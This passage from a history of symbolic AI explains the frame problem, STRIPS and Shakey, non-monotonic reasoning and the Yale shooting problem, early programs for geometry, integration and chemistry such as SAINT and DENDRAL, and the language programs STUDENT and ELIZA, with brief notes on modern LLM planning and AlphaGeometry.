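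- If z is clear in s, and z is not y, then z is still clear after put(x, y).
- If u is on v in s, and u is not x, then u is still on v after put(x, y).

The first rule allows the second move. The second rule shows that B is still on C afterwards, so the tower is complete.

If the blocks also have colours and somebody can paint them, the program needs a rule that moving a block leaves its colour alone. It also needs rules that painting a block does not move it or put anything on top of it. In general, each action needs a statement about each kind of changeable fact. With 10 actions and 20 kinds of fact, that makes up to

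10 × 20 = 200

statements. If each action changes two kinds of fact, 20 of the statements describe changes and 180 say that nothing changes. An eleventh action adds up to 20 more statements, and a twenty-first kind of fact adds up to 10. Variables keep the total from being worse, since one statement can cover every block.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem when they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because they had not included the premises that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number and that the other person was still at home. They added these conditions to the rule about looking up numbers and admitted that this was "quite ad hoc".

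The statements take work to write, and the prover then has to use them. To carry 20 facts through a plan of ten steps, it may need 200 small deductions, most of which show only that a fact has not changed. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) considered this the more serious of two drawbacks of Green's system. The other was that the system mixed its search for a sequence of actions with its search for proofs about a single situation, which they said led to "gross inefficiency".

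The statements can also be false. In one of Green's axioms for a robot, pushing one object leaves all the others where they are. He pointed out that this is false if the pushed object hits another one.

In 1970 nobody had a general solution to the frame problem. In *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, Raphael (1970) surveyed the approaches people were trying and invited readers to suggest improvements. McCarthy and Hayes had sketched one possibility, which was to list only what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same.

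### STRIPS

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at SRI built a planner on that idea. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe each action by a precondition and two lists. The delete list contains the facts that may no longer be true after the action, and the add list contains the facts that become true. For pushing object k from place m to place n, the description is:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
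| Precondition | the robot is at m; k is at m |
| Delete list | the robot is at m; k is at m |
| Add list | the robot is at n; k is at n |

To work out the result of a push, the program removes the facts on the first list, adds those on the second and keeps the rest, so it does not have to prove that the walls are still standing. In the example with 10 actions and 20 kinds of fact, a person writes 10 descriptions of what changes and does not have to write the 180 statements about what stays the same.

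STRIPS still used logic, but only to reason about one situation at a time. It searched for a sequence of actions by means-ends analysis, the method of GPS. Suppose the robot is at location a, three boxes are at locations b, c and d, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place.

1. The theorem prover tries to prove that the goal already holds, and fails. STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the present situation and the goal.
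2. It looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue. Pushing box 2 to b would do so, since box 1 is already there.
3. That action requires the robot to be where box 2 is, which becomes a subgoal. Going from a to c achieves it.
4. STRIPS applies both actions to its model of the world and tries the original goal again. Box 3 is still missing, so it repeats the process.

The finished plan is to go to c, push box 2 to b, go to d and push box 3 to b. Green's prover had failed to solve this problem, though it had solved an easier version that needed only two actions.

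Fikes and Nilsson also tested STRIPS on a model of five connected areas, with boxes, doors and a light switch:

| Task | Actions in the plan | Total time | Time spent proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light switch | 6 | 113 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 123 seconds | 105 seconds |

The switch was too high for the robot to reach without standing on a box. In the plan that STRIPS found, the robot walks to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off again, pushes it to the switch, climbs back up and turns on the light. The first climb is useless, but STRIPS tended to follow one line of search to the end and accepted the first plan that worked.

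The method avoids the frame problem by assuming that an action changes only what is on its lists. This assumption fails when an action has indirect effects. If a cup stands on a box and the robot pushes the box, the description above updates the box's position but not the cup's. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with part of this problem. If the program had deduced that two boxes were next to each other, it recorded the positions this conclusion depended on and dropped the conclusion when one of them changed. But a person still had to foresee every change to a basic fact.

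In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and said that it took many years for anyone to make it precise. STRIPS also assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that only the planner's own actions changed anything. Even so, most research on automatic planning used its framework for many years. Fikes and Nilsson suggested that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for any early progress, which seems right, given that Green's more general system had failed on a problem with three boxes.

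### Shakey

SRI developed STRIPS, like A*, for its robot Shakey. Shakey was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers. It had no arms and could move things only by pushing them. A large computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. It was named for the way its camera shook when it moved. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson 1984) collects the project's technical reports from 1966 to 1972.

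One of the reports calls the robot's first surroundings "real, but contrived". The objects were boxes and wedges the team had built and painted red, grey or white. They had first used black, but it did not reflect enough light for the range-finder. Evenly spaced ceiling lights and pale walls almost eliminated shadows. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and a dark strip along the bottom of the walls showed where the floor ended.

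By 1971 Shakey had a faster computer and a larger world, with six rooms and a hallway. Its model of this world began with 170 axioms, which gave the positions of walls, doors and boxes and which doors joined which rooms. Nilsson describes this as quite large compared with what earlier problem solvers had used. STRIPS planned with actions such as going through a door or pushing a box. Ready-made routines carried out each action, corrected small errors and steered around obstacles, so STRIPS did not have to reason about wheels or angles.

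The reports describe a planned experiment and the results the team expected. Shakey was to block a certain door with a box. Its planned route led through a "mystery room" whose contents were missing from its model, and the team would put an extra box in front of that room's exit. Shakey was to take a picture, detect the obstacle and add it to its model. STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with letters in place of particular rooms and doors. The program that carried out plans could therefore fill in another room and send the robot round the other way without a new plan from STRIPS.

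This supervising program dealt with a difficulty that chess and theorem proving don't have, which is that an action may not have its intended result. A box may slip, or the robot may stop short. The actual situation therefore often differed from the planned one, usually in ways that didn't matter. Fikes and Nilsson's solution was to work out in advance which facts had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action, the program first checked whether the goal already held. If not, it looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions were met and continued from there. This allowed it to skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. It asked for a new plan only if the conditions weren't met at any point. However, it assumed that the robot's sensor data was correct.

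Shakey showed that one machine could combine logical descriptions, planning and movement. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work in an ordinary office, because the team had chosen the objects, paint and lighting to suit the programs, and somebody had listed in advance every kind of object that could be in Shakey's environment.

### Conclusions that have to go

STRIPS could delete a fact when an action made it false. A different difficulty arises when the world has not changed and the program simply learns more. Suppose it holds these two sentences:

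- For all x, if x is a bird, x can fly.
- Tweety is a bird.

Suppose a program is given the premises that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird. It concludes that Tweety can fly. Then someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins cannot fly. A person would drop the earlier conclusion, but classical logic does not permit this. A proof depends only on the premises it uses, so it remains valid when others are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. The program can now prove both that Tweety can fly and that Tweety cannot, and in classical logic a contradiction can be used to prove anything.

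Changing the first sentence to "all birds except penguins can fly" doesn't help much. The program would then have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin before it could conclude that Tweety can fly, and the sentence would still be wrong about ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. McCarthy and Hayes had the same trouble with their telephone call. The page might be missing from the book, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the number, or the system might be out of order. They could always think of more obstacles, so they could not exclude each one separately.

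They suggested adding the word "normally" to the logic. If something is normally true and consistent with everything else the program holds, the program may conclude that it is probably true. They did not attach a number to "probably" because they thought the information needed to give every sentence a probability was not usually available. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. One obstacle, which follows from the results of Church and Turing, is that no procedure can always determine whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent.

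McCarthy later developed a more exact method called circumscription. Akman (1995), in *V. Lifschitz, ed., Formalizing Common Sense*, a review of McCarthy's collected papers, describes it as assuming that the only objects with a certain property are those that the program can show to have it. For the birds, the property is being abnormal:

- If x is a bird and x is not abnormal, x can fly.
- Penguins cannot fly.

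Circumscription considers only the ways the world could be that fit the given facts and have as few abnormal things as possible. "As few as possible" means that no abnormal thing could become normal without contradicting a given fact or making something else abnormal. If the program is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, nothing has to be abnormal, so the program concludes that Tweety can fly. If it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, Tweety has to be abnormal, and the program no longer draws that conclusion. Logics in which a new fact can remove a conclusion are called non-monotonic.

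### A loaded gun at Yale

Circumscription also seemed to solve the frame problem. A single rule could replace the 180 statements: a fact that holds before an action still holds afterwards, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fact. The program would then assume as little abnormality as possible.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987) that this goes wrong in a very simple case. Fred is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. Shooting with a loaded gun kills him. Anyone who hears this story expects Fred to die, but the axioms also allow a different story:

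| Action | Expected story | Unexpected story |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun is loaded | The gun is loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Fred stays alive |
| Abnormal events | Fred stops being alive | The gun stops being loaded |

Each story has one abnormal event, and neither event can be removed without bringing in the other. Circumscription therefore gives no reason to prefer the expected story, and the program can conclude only that one of the two happened. People reject the unexpected story because nothing in it causes the gun to become unloaded, but the rule counts abnormal events without taking causes into account.

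Raymond Reiter of the University of Toronto published a widely used answer in 1991, in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. It needs only classical logic. For each kind of changeable fact, he wrote one axiom that lists everything that can make it true or false. For the gun, the axiom is:

The gun is loaded after an action exactly when either the action loads it or it was already loaded and the action does not unload it.

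Waiting is not one of the actions that unload a gun, so the gun is still loaded when somebody shoots, and Fred dies. With 20 kinds of fact and 10 actions, this takes one such axiom for each kind of fact, one axiom for each action stating when it is possible, and the assumption that actions with different names are different. That is about 30 statements, compared with up to 200.

Reiter's axioms state exactly, in logic, an assumption much like the one behind STRIPS, that somebody has listed every way a fact can change. He called this a simple solution "sometimes", because indirect effects, such as the cup moving with the box, need extra work. The method also lacks some of what McCarthy wanted from the Advice Taker. Telling the program about a new action that unloads guns takes more than adding a sentence, because the old axiom rules out any other way of unloading them. Somebody has to replace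 that axiom, or a program has to regenerate it from a longer list of effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the narrow, technical problem "largely solved". Philosophers have since given more attention to the wider problem of how anyone who knows many things can tell which of them a new event affects without checking them all. Reiter's axioms do not solve this wider problem. They state what follows from the facts a program is using, but Bar-Hillel had asked how the program would find the right facts to use.

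### Language models on the same problems

Researchers still describe planning problems by the preconditions and effects of actions, usually in PDDL, a language that grew out of the STRIPS format. These descriptions are convenient for testing language models, because a simple program can check any plan by applying its actions one by one.

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave such problems to three models and compared them with LAMA, an established planner that works by search. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. The researchers then replaced the names of the objects and actions with meaningless ones, which doesn't change the logic of the problems. All three models did worse, though their performance dropped less than that of older models in earlier tests.

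## Programs for geometry, calculus and chemistry

Green's planner failed on a problem with three boxes, but other symbolic programs of the same period solved examination problems in geometry and calculus and identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. These programs searched in much the same ways as the Logic Theorist and GPS. Each also contained a good deal of knowledge about a single subject, which people had written down fairly exactly.

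### Geometry with a diagram

Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM proved theorems in school geometry and found its first proof in 1959. Like the Logic Theorist, it started from the goal and looked for statements that would establish it.

Coordinates turn statements of elementary plane geometry into algebraic statements about real numbers, and the logician Alfred Tarski had found a procedure that decides all such statements. Davis calls this method "utterly unfeasible" in practice. Wang's complete method had made heuristics unnecessary in propositional logic, but a geometry program still needed guidance, which Gelernter's program got from a diagram.

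Suppose the line BD cuts the angle at B in half. Points A and C lie on the two sides of the angle, with right angles at A (between AB and AD) and at C (between CB and CD). The goal is to prove that AD = CD. Along with these premises, a person gives the program coordinates for a figure that satisfies them, such as B (0, 0), D (5, 0), A (3.2, 2.4) and C (3.2, −2.4). In this figure AD and CD are 3 units long, AB and CB are 4, and BD is 5. A backward search could then go as follows:

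1. AD and CD are equal if both are equal to some third length. AB is a candidate, but it measures 4 and AD measures 3, so the program drops this subgoal.
2. They are also equal if they are matching sides of congruent triangles. The program could match triangle ABD with triangle DBC, taking the corners in that order. That would require AB to equal DB, but they measure 4 and 5, so it drops this subgoal too.
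3. It could instead match ABD with CBD. All the measurements agree, so it tries to prove that these triangles are congruent.
4. The angles at B are equal by assumption, the angles at A and C are both right angles, and the triangles share the side BD. Two angles and a side are enough.

If a statement is false in a figure that satisfies the premises, it cannot follow from them. Barring rounding errors, the program can therefore safely drop it, whereas the Logic Theorist's similarity test could discard a theorem that the proof needed. However, a statement that is true in the diagram may not be provable. If the chosen coordinates happen to make two unrelated lines equal in length, the program may waste time trying to prove that they always are.

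The program also used symmetry. Swapping A and C in this problem leaves the premises unchanged, so when the program proves something about A, it can conclude the same about C without a second proof.

Gelernter and his colleagues took their test problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations, and the program solved many of them. A person had to supply the axioms and useful theorems, the premises and goal in a formal notation, and the diagram's coordinates, so the program never had to interpret a drawing.

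Many school proofs depend on a line that is not in the original figure, and a later version of the program could add some lines when it got stuck. In 1957 the logician Abraham Robinson (not the Robinson who invented resolution) pointed out that such extra points and lines are like the terms that a first-order prover substitutes for its variables. Choosing a helpful line is therefore as hard, in general, as choosing the right substitutions, the problem on which Gilmore's program failed.

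### SAINT and its successors

Differentiation, McCarthy's LISP exercise, has a rule for every way of building up an expression, but integration, the reverse operation, does not. For example, no general rule gives the integral of a product from the integrals of its factors. Students therefore learn a collection of methods and some sense of when to try each one. In a doctoral thesis supervised by Minsky at MIT, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, Slagle (1961) presented SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator), a program that took the same approach.

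SAINT first compared a problem with a table of standard integrals. If none fitted, it applied transformations that are almost always right, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into separate integrals. These simplify a problem without adding alternatives to the search tree, so SAINT used them before it tried heuristic transformations, mostly substitutions, which might not help. It added the problems produced by the heuristic transformations to a list and continued with the one that looked simplest.

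Take the integral

∫ x⁴ / (1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

1. No standard form fits and no sure step helps. The expression 1 − x² suggests the substitution x = sin y, which gives ∫ sin⁴y / cos⁴y dy.
2. There are now several ways to continue. The program can rewrite the expression as tan⁴y or as 1/cot⁴y, or it can substitute z = tan(y/2), which gives ∫ 32z⁴ / ((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴) dz. The first looks simplest.
3. Substituting z = tan y in ∫ tan⁴y dy gives ∫ z⁴ / (1 + z²) dz.
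4. From here the steps are sure. Dividing out the fraction gives z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), and the sum splits into three integrals.
5. These come to z³/3, −z and the angle whose tangent is z, which is y. The answer is (tan³y)/3 − tan y + y, where y is the angle whose sine is x.

Only one of the alternatives in step 2 has to succeed, but all three parts in step 4 do. SAINT's tree contained both kinds of branching, so the program had to keep track of which subproblems still mattered.

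Slagle tested SAINT on 86 problems, many of them from MIT's freshman calculus examinations. It solved 84, taking an average of 2.4 minutes each, and Slagle compared it to a good freshman. He had supplied SAINT with the table, the transformations, the signs that a transformation might help and the measure of simplicity.

Joel Moses, another of Minsky's students, thought that more knowledge of calculus could replace much of this search. His *Symbolic Integration* (1967) described a program called SIN that solved all 86 problems. Its first stage checked whether the expression contained an inner function and that function's derivative, apart from a constant factor. In x·e^(x²), for example, the inner function x² has the derivative 2x, so the integral is e^(x²)/2. This method alone solved half of SAINT's problems.

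For harder problems, SIN analysed the expression, chose a method and usually kept to it. SAINT often could not keep to one method because it lacked the necessary tools. Given ∫ cot⁴x dx, SAINT might substitute y = tan x and get ∫ 1 / (y⁴(1 + y²)) dy, which it could not solve, so it also had to try y = cot x. SIN had a general method for fractions like this one and did not need the second substitution.

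SIN was often more than a hundred times faster than SAINT, judging by SAINT's published times, but Moses warned that the comparison was misleading because most of the gain came from running compiled code. Under equally good conditions, SIN would have been only about three times faster. More importantly, SIN could prove that some expressions, including e^(x²), have no integral that can be written with the ordinary functions. When SAINT failed, the user could not tell whether no such formula existed or the program had missed it. SIN also found small errors in a physicist's answers to eleven difficult integrals, though it needed some help to solve them.

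Moses then helped build MACSYMA, a large system for algebra and calculus that began at MIT in 1968 and used SIN's methods for integration. At about the same time, the mathematician Robert Risch worked out a systematic procedure for a wide class of integrals, which further reduced the need for the trial and error SAINT had used. Maxima, a free program still in use, descends directly from MACSYMA, and Mathematica and Maple do the same kind of work. Researchers in this field gradually replaced heuristics with algorithms, but the programs still rewrite expressions by explicit rules.

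### DENDRAL: plan, generate and test

The DENDRAL project began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, wanted a program that could work out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and records the mass and abundance of each fragment. The chemist usually knows the molecule's formula, such as C₈H₁₆O, but not which atoms are joined to which.

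*Heuristic DENDRAL*, a 1969 paper by Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, traces the DENDRAL program's work on 3-octanone (C₈H₁₆O). Lederberg had invented an algorithm that lists every possible structure without rings exactly once. It uses only the number of bonds each kind of atom forms: four for carbon, two for oxygen and one for hydrogen. For this formula it gives 790 structures. The chemists also supplied a list of arrangements too unstable to exist. The relevant one here is an OH group on a carbon double-bonded to another carbon, and excluding it leaves 698 structures.

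So far the program has not used the spectrum. Its planning stage looks for patterns that chemists associate with particular groups of atoms. Besides the general signs of a ketone (a molecule in which a carbon atom between two others has a double bond to oxygen), an ethyl ketone has to produce four high peaks. The whole molecule has mass 128, and "high" means at least 11 per cent of the tallest peak:

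| Required peak | Mass | Height in this spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 57 | 80% |
| 72 | 72 | 44% |
| Whole molecule minus 29 | 99 | 31% |
| Whole molecule minus 57 | 71 | 36% |

Three of these peaks appear because the molecule tends to break next to the carbon that holds the oxygen. If it loses the ethyl group on one side (two carbons, mass 29), a fragment of mass 99 remains. If it breaks on the other side, the pieces have masses 71 and 57.

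All four peaks are present, so the plan requires an ethyl ketone. The tests for ten other groups fail, so the plan excludes them. The generator then treats the required group, which contains six of the eight carbons, as a single large atom and only places the other two. It produces three structures instead of 698, and the first is 3-octanone.

In the last stage, the program predicts a spectrum for each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well the predictions match the real spectrum. It considers each bond in turn, estimates how likely that bond is to break, and allows for rearrangements of the pieces. Chemists did not fully understand these processes. Buchanan and colleagues admitted that they had made many decisions for simplicity, in deference to professionals' intuitions, or "out of ignorance".

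A paper published in 1971 by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, *On Generality and Problem Solving*, lists four candidates for 3-octanone instead of three, with the correct one ranked first. Four is the number of ways to arrange the far end of the chain, and the earlier run had left out the most branched one. The paper also reports results for amino acids, for which the program used stability rules and a crude theory of how molecules break up:

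| Amino acid | Possible structures | After stability rules | After using the spectrum | Rank of correct structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | tied for 2nd |

The most striking results were for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. One amine with 20 carbon atoms has 14,715,813 possible structures. Planning with the mass spectrum alone left 1,284,792 candidates. A second instrument then supplied the number of methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens attached), which left only the correct structure. The amine problems averaged about half a second each.

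By 1970 DENDRAL had solved hundreds of problems. For some families of molecules it matched or surpassed the best human analysts, but Feigenbaum and colleagues described its performance on most of chemistry as that of a novice, "or worse". The tests were not entirely independent of the rules, because when a run failed, the chemists studied the output and the team changed the program. For two of the ketones in the 1971 results, an earlier version had excluded the correct answer.

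### What the three subjects had in common

These subjects suited explicit rules for reasons that have little to do with how hard people find them. They largely met five conditions for a well-structured domain:

| Condition | Geometry program | SAINT | DENDRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list of objects | Points, lines and angles of the figure | Expressions built from familiar functions | The atoms in the formula |
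| Exact rules | Axioms and theorems | Rules of calculus | Exact for bonds, approximate for how molecules break |
| An agreed notation | Names for points and lines | Algebra | Structural formulas |
| A mechanical test of success | Check each step of the proof | Differentiate the answer | Compare spectra, though several candidates may fit |
| Inputs already in symbols | Typed premises and coordinates | A typed formula | A list of masses and heights from an instrument |

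A closed list of objects lets a program generate every possibility, or at least identify what it leaves out. Exact rules matter most in long chains of reasoning. If each of twenty steps is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all twenty are right only about 36 per cent of the time. A mechanical test lets the program make many bad guesses, because it can detect a good one. The last condition removes perception from the task, which is why Gelernter's program needed coordinates rather than a picture.

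DENDRAL met two of the conditions only in part, which suggests that the boundary is not sharp. Simon (1973) argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that there is no real boundary. His six requirements for a well-structured problem resemble the conditions above, but he added that the program's model must predict the effects of actions in the outside world with complete accuracy, and that all the basic operations must be practical as well as possible in principle.

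Even Simon's best examples of well-structured problems did not fully meet his criteria. A person may solve a logic problem with a truth table or by analogy with another proof, and neither is a move within the original system. In chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but no machine can calculate it, so a program maximises an approximate score instead. Each reply by the opponent may then show that the score was misleading and change the problem. Simon concluded that choosing one move may be a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game is not.

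At the other extreme, Simon put an architect designing an original house. The architect starts with no definite test for a good design and no complete list of materials or shapes. Models and drawings do not fully predict how the building will behave; Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked. Simon nevertheless thought that AI needed no fundamentally new methods for such problems. He argued that any problem looks ill-structured to a solver that works one step at a time and keeps retrieving new information from a huge memory or from the world.

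His paper argues convincingly that structure is a matter of degree and depends on the solver, but it is less convincing on whether existing methods were enough. He wrote that the world presents ill-structured problems, which become well-structured only "in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". In all three programs here, people did that preparation. Simon and Newell replied that if preparation were the whole difficulty, only the first problem of each kind would be hard, since later ones could reuse the same formulation. This is true, and 3-octanone did take searching even after Lederberg had written his algorithm. But it also means that a program without such a formulation must first find one, which none of these programs could do.

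### Micro-worlds

Where no suitable subject existed, researchers could invent a micro-world, a small artificial domain, such as toy blocks on a table, in which a programmer can list everything relevant. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert made micro-worlds a central part of research at MIT around 1970. They knew that micro-worlds were simplified to the point of being false, and compared them to a fairyland. Physicists also begin with frictionless surfaces and add friction later, and researchers hoped AI could advance in the same way, by enlarging the micro-worlds or joining them together.

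Starting with a simplified world and adding detail later worked less well in AI than in physics. Friction adds a term to an equation that remains valid, but a new kind of object in a micro-world may interact with all the old ones, as the 200 statements of the frame problem showed. A larger world also gives a program more to search. Most importantly, the small world was manageable because the programmer had a complete list of what was in it, and nobody could write such a list for an ordinary kitchen.

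The DENDRAL team ran into a mild form of this difficulty within chemistry. After succeeding with ketones and ethers, which contain oxygen, they moved on to amines, which contain nitrogen. Nitrogen forms three bonds where oxygen forms two, so there were many more possible structures, and simply extending the earlier planning techniques proved "grossly inadequate". The team had to develop more detailed rules and use data from the second instrument.

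### Knowledge and what it cost

Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that DENDRAL solved some amine problems up to 30,000 times faster with its specialised rules than with its most general methods. They concluded that a program's power comes mainly from knowledge of its subject, and that broad applicability tends to make it weaker. Feigenbaum later said their 1971 paper was the first to publish this generalisation, in the words "knowledge is power". The generalisation ran against the hopes behind GPS and the Advice Taker, but Moses had reached a similar view. He complained that AI researchers had turned away from complex subjects towards general methods, which they tested on toy problems.

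DENDRAL needed its chemical knowledge in a form that suited the search. The predictor contained the team's best theory of how molecules break up, so the team tried consulting it each time the generator added a piece to a structure. This failed because the predictor was too slow and its theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, whereas the generator started in the middle and worked outwards. The planning rules expressed some of the same theory, and the program could apply them with little computation before the search began.

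The team also kept using general methods. When DENDRAL had no specialist rules for a family of molecules, it fell back on generating and testing candidate structures, and all its specialist rules depended on a general representation of structures. The evidence therefore better supports adding knowledge to a search than replacing search with knowledge. It also comes from chemistry, where experts had a partial theory and could check a result against a known compound.

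Most of the rules had to come from people. To build the list of unstable arrangements, the team suggested some entries, ran the generator, inspected the output for absurd molecules and repeated these steps. For the planning rules, a chemist and a member of the project worked through examples together at the computer. The chemists often had to analyse their own decisions before anyone could turn them into rules. Feigenbaum and colleagues called this process "tedious and expensive".

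DENDRAL's developers automated part of the work of adding knowledge to the program. A question-and-answer routine let a chemist type in the peaks that identify a new group, and another program derived planning rules for amines and other families from the theory of how molecules break. In their retrospective, *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) described the project's strategy as seeking generality by automating the acquisition of specialised knowledge. However, deriving rules this way requires a theory, which many kinds of expertise lack.

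DENDRAL became the model for expert systems, programs that apply an expert's rules to a narrow task. MYCIN, for example, advised on infections. Many companies built such systems in the 1980s. One of the best known, XCON, checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which components each computer needed. It was useful for years, but it grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep revising them as the products changed. Other systems gave poor answers to questions just outside their subject, without indicating that the questions were outside it. In the late 1980s, companies found many expert systems too expensive to maintain, and the market for specialised AI software and machines shrank sharply. The technique survived in tax software, credit checks and similar applications, where the rules have to be written down anyway.

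### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, first published in 2024, proves geometry theorems as Gelernter's program did, but divides the work between a symbolic part and a language model. The symbolic part applies fixed geometrical rules to the premises and derives everything it can. If the results don't include the statement to be proved, the language model adds a point or line, and the symbolic part starts again with the larger figure. The model learned which additions to make from millions of theorems and proofs that a program had generated, so nobody had to specify how to choose a helpful point or line.

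In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced an improved version, AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In February 2025 its developers reported that it had solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Its proofs consist of explicit steps that a person can check. People still wrote the rules and the formal language, and some Olympiad problems cannot be expressed in that language. In the summer of 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem directly from the English text, without a separate symbolic part.

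## Programs that read English

Gelernter's geometry program, SAINT and DENDRAL worked on problems that people had already put into symbols. In the same years, other programmers wanted their programs to start from ordinary English sentences. Some of these programs gave surprisingly sensible answers, but most analyzed sentences far less than a reader would guess from those answers.

### STUDENT

Daniel Bobrow wrote STUDENT in LISP for a doctorate at MIT under Minsky. The program, described in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964), solved algebra problems like those in school textbooks. Bobrow chose algebra because a program could store what it had read as equations and solve them by known methods. By his modest definition, a program understands a restricted part of English if it accepts sentences from that part and answers questions about the information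 in them.

One of his examples gives the number of customers Tom gets as twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs. It adds that Tom runs 45 advertisements, and asks how many customers he gets. STUDENT goes through these steps:

1. It makes some fixed substitutions. "Twice" becomes "2 times", and "square of" becomes "square".
2. It looks up each word in a dictionary and tags the important ones. "Times", "square", "percent" and "of" can stand for operations, "gets" is a verb and "what" introduces a question.
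3. It splits the text wherever certain patterns fit. "If ..., what ..." separates the facts from the question, and a comma followed by "and" separates one fact from the next. This leaves three short sentences.
4. It reads "A is B" as an equation and breaks up each side at the words for operations. "Of" means multiplication if a number comes just before it. Otherwise it is part of a name.
5. It solves the equations.

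The equations in this case are:

- (number of customers Tom gets) = 2 × (0.2 × (number of advertisements he runs))²
- (number of advertisements he runs) = 45
- X = (number of customers Tom gets)

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162, which STUDENT prints as its answer. The phrases in brackets are only labels, and the program has no information about customers or advertising.

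A small change of wording can break this. STUDENT treats any two phrases that differ as names for different quantities. If the second fact had been about "the number of ads he runs", the program would have had four unknowns and only three equations. It would then have listed the unknowns and prompted the user for another relationship between them.

Bobrow gave the program a few ways to match phrases that were nearly the same. It could match "the number of soldiers they have" with "the number of soldiers the Russians have", because only a pronoun differs. It could also match a phrase with a longer one that contained it, such as "gas consumption" with "gas consumption of my car". But it could not identify "successful candidates" as the students who had passed the admissions test unless someone supplied that fact.

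Other wordings produced wrong equations. Given "the number of times I went to the movies", STUDENT took "times" as a multiplication sign and multiplied "number of" by "I went to the movies". In "2 of the boys who passed", it took "of" as multiplication and multiplied "the boys who passed" by 2. Given a sentence stating that Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears, it split the sentence at the last comma and treated "4 pears" as a separate sentence. Bobrow thought he could fix the "of" mistake by checking whether the number before "of" was less than 1, but fixing the comma mistake required a much more sophisticated grammar.

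STUDENT could also draw on stored facts. In one problem, a span is 9 inches, a fathom is 6 feet, and the task is to find how many spans make a fathom. The text does not connect inches with feet, so the program looked up the fact that a foot is 12 inches and found the answer, 8. It had no suitable fact for a question about the weight of a ship's cargo, so the user had to type in that the cargo is the difference between the gross and net weights.

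STUDENT could be quick on wordings that it covered. In one old riddle, Mary is 24, which is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was the age that Ann is now. The program turned "was when" into "was K years ago" and got two equations, 24 − K = Ann and 24 = 2 × (Ann − K). It took less than a minute to find that Ann is 18, whereas a graduate student needed more than five minutes. But STUDENT could not solve most problems in standard textbooks as printed. Bobrow could usually find a paraphrase that worked, but this meant that a person had already done much of the understanding.

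### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, also from MIT, kept up a typed conversation without any model of its subject. Keywords in the user's sentence triggered rules that took the sentence apart, and other rules built a reply from the pieces (Weizenbaum, 1966). The rules were in a separate script, and the best-known one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who turns most remarks back on the patient.

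Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a psychiatrist asks about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient assumes the question is meant to get them talking, rather than that the psychiatrist knows nothing about fishing.

Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, got the original program running again and published some of its conversations. Suppose the user types "your foot itches":

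1. The program looks for keywords and chooses the one with the highest rank. Here the only keyword is "your".
2. The rule for "your" changes it to "my", because what the user calls "your foot" is "my foot" from the program's side.
3. The program matches the result with the pattern (0 MY 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The third piece is therefore "foot itches".
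4. The first reply on the list for this pattern is WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY 3. The program replaces the 3 with the third piece and prints "Why are you concerned over my foot itches".

The reply is ungrammatical because its form suits "my foot" but not "my foot itches", and the rule does not distinguish a noun from a whole clause. When the user repeats a sentence, the program moves to the next reply on the list. For "your spoon is too big", it produced "What about your own spoon is too big".

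Lane and colleagues also added a rule for "hi" and typed "hi to all my friends". The program ignored the greeting and answered "Your friends", because "my" had a higher rank. After they raised the rank of "hi", the program used the new rule. The ranks decided which part of a sentence got a reply, and somebody had to set them in advance.

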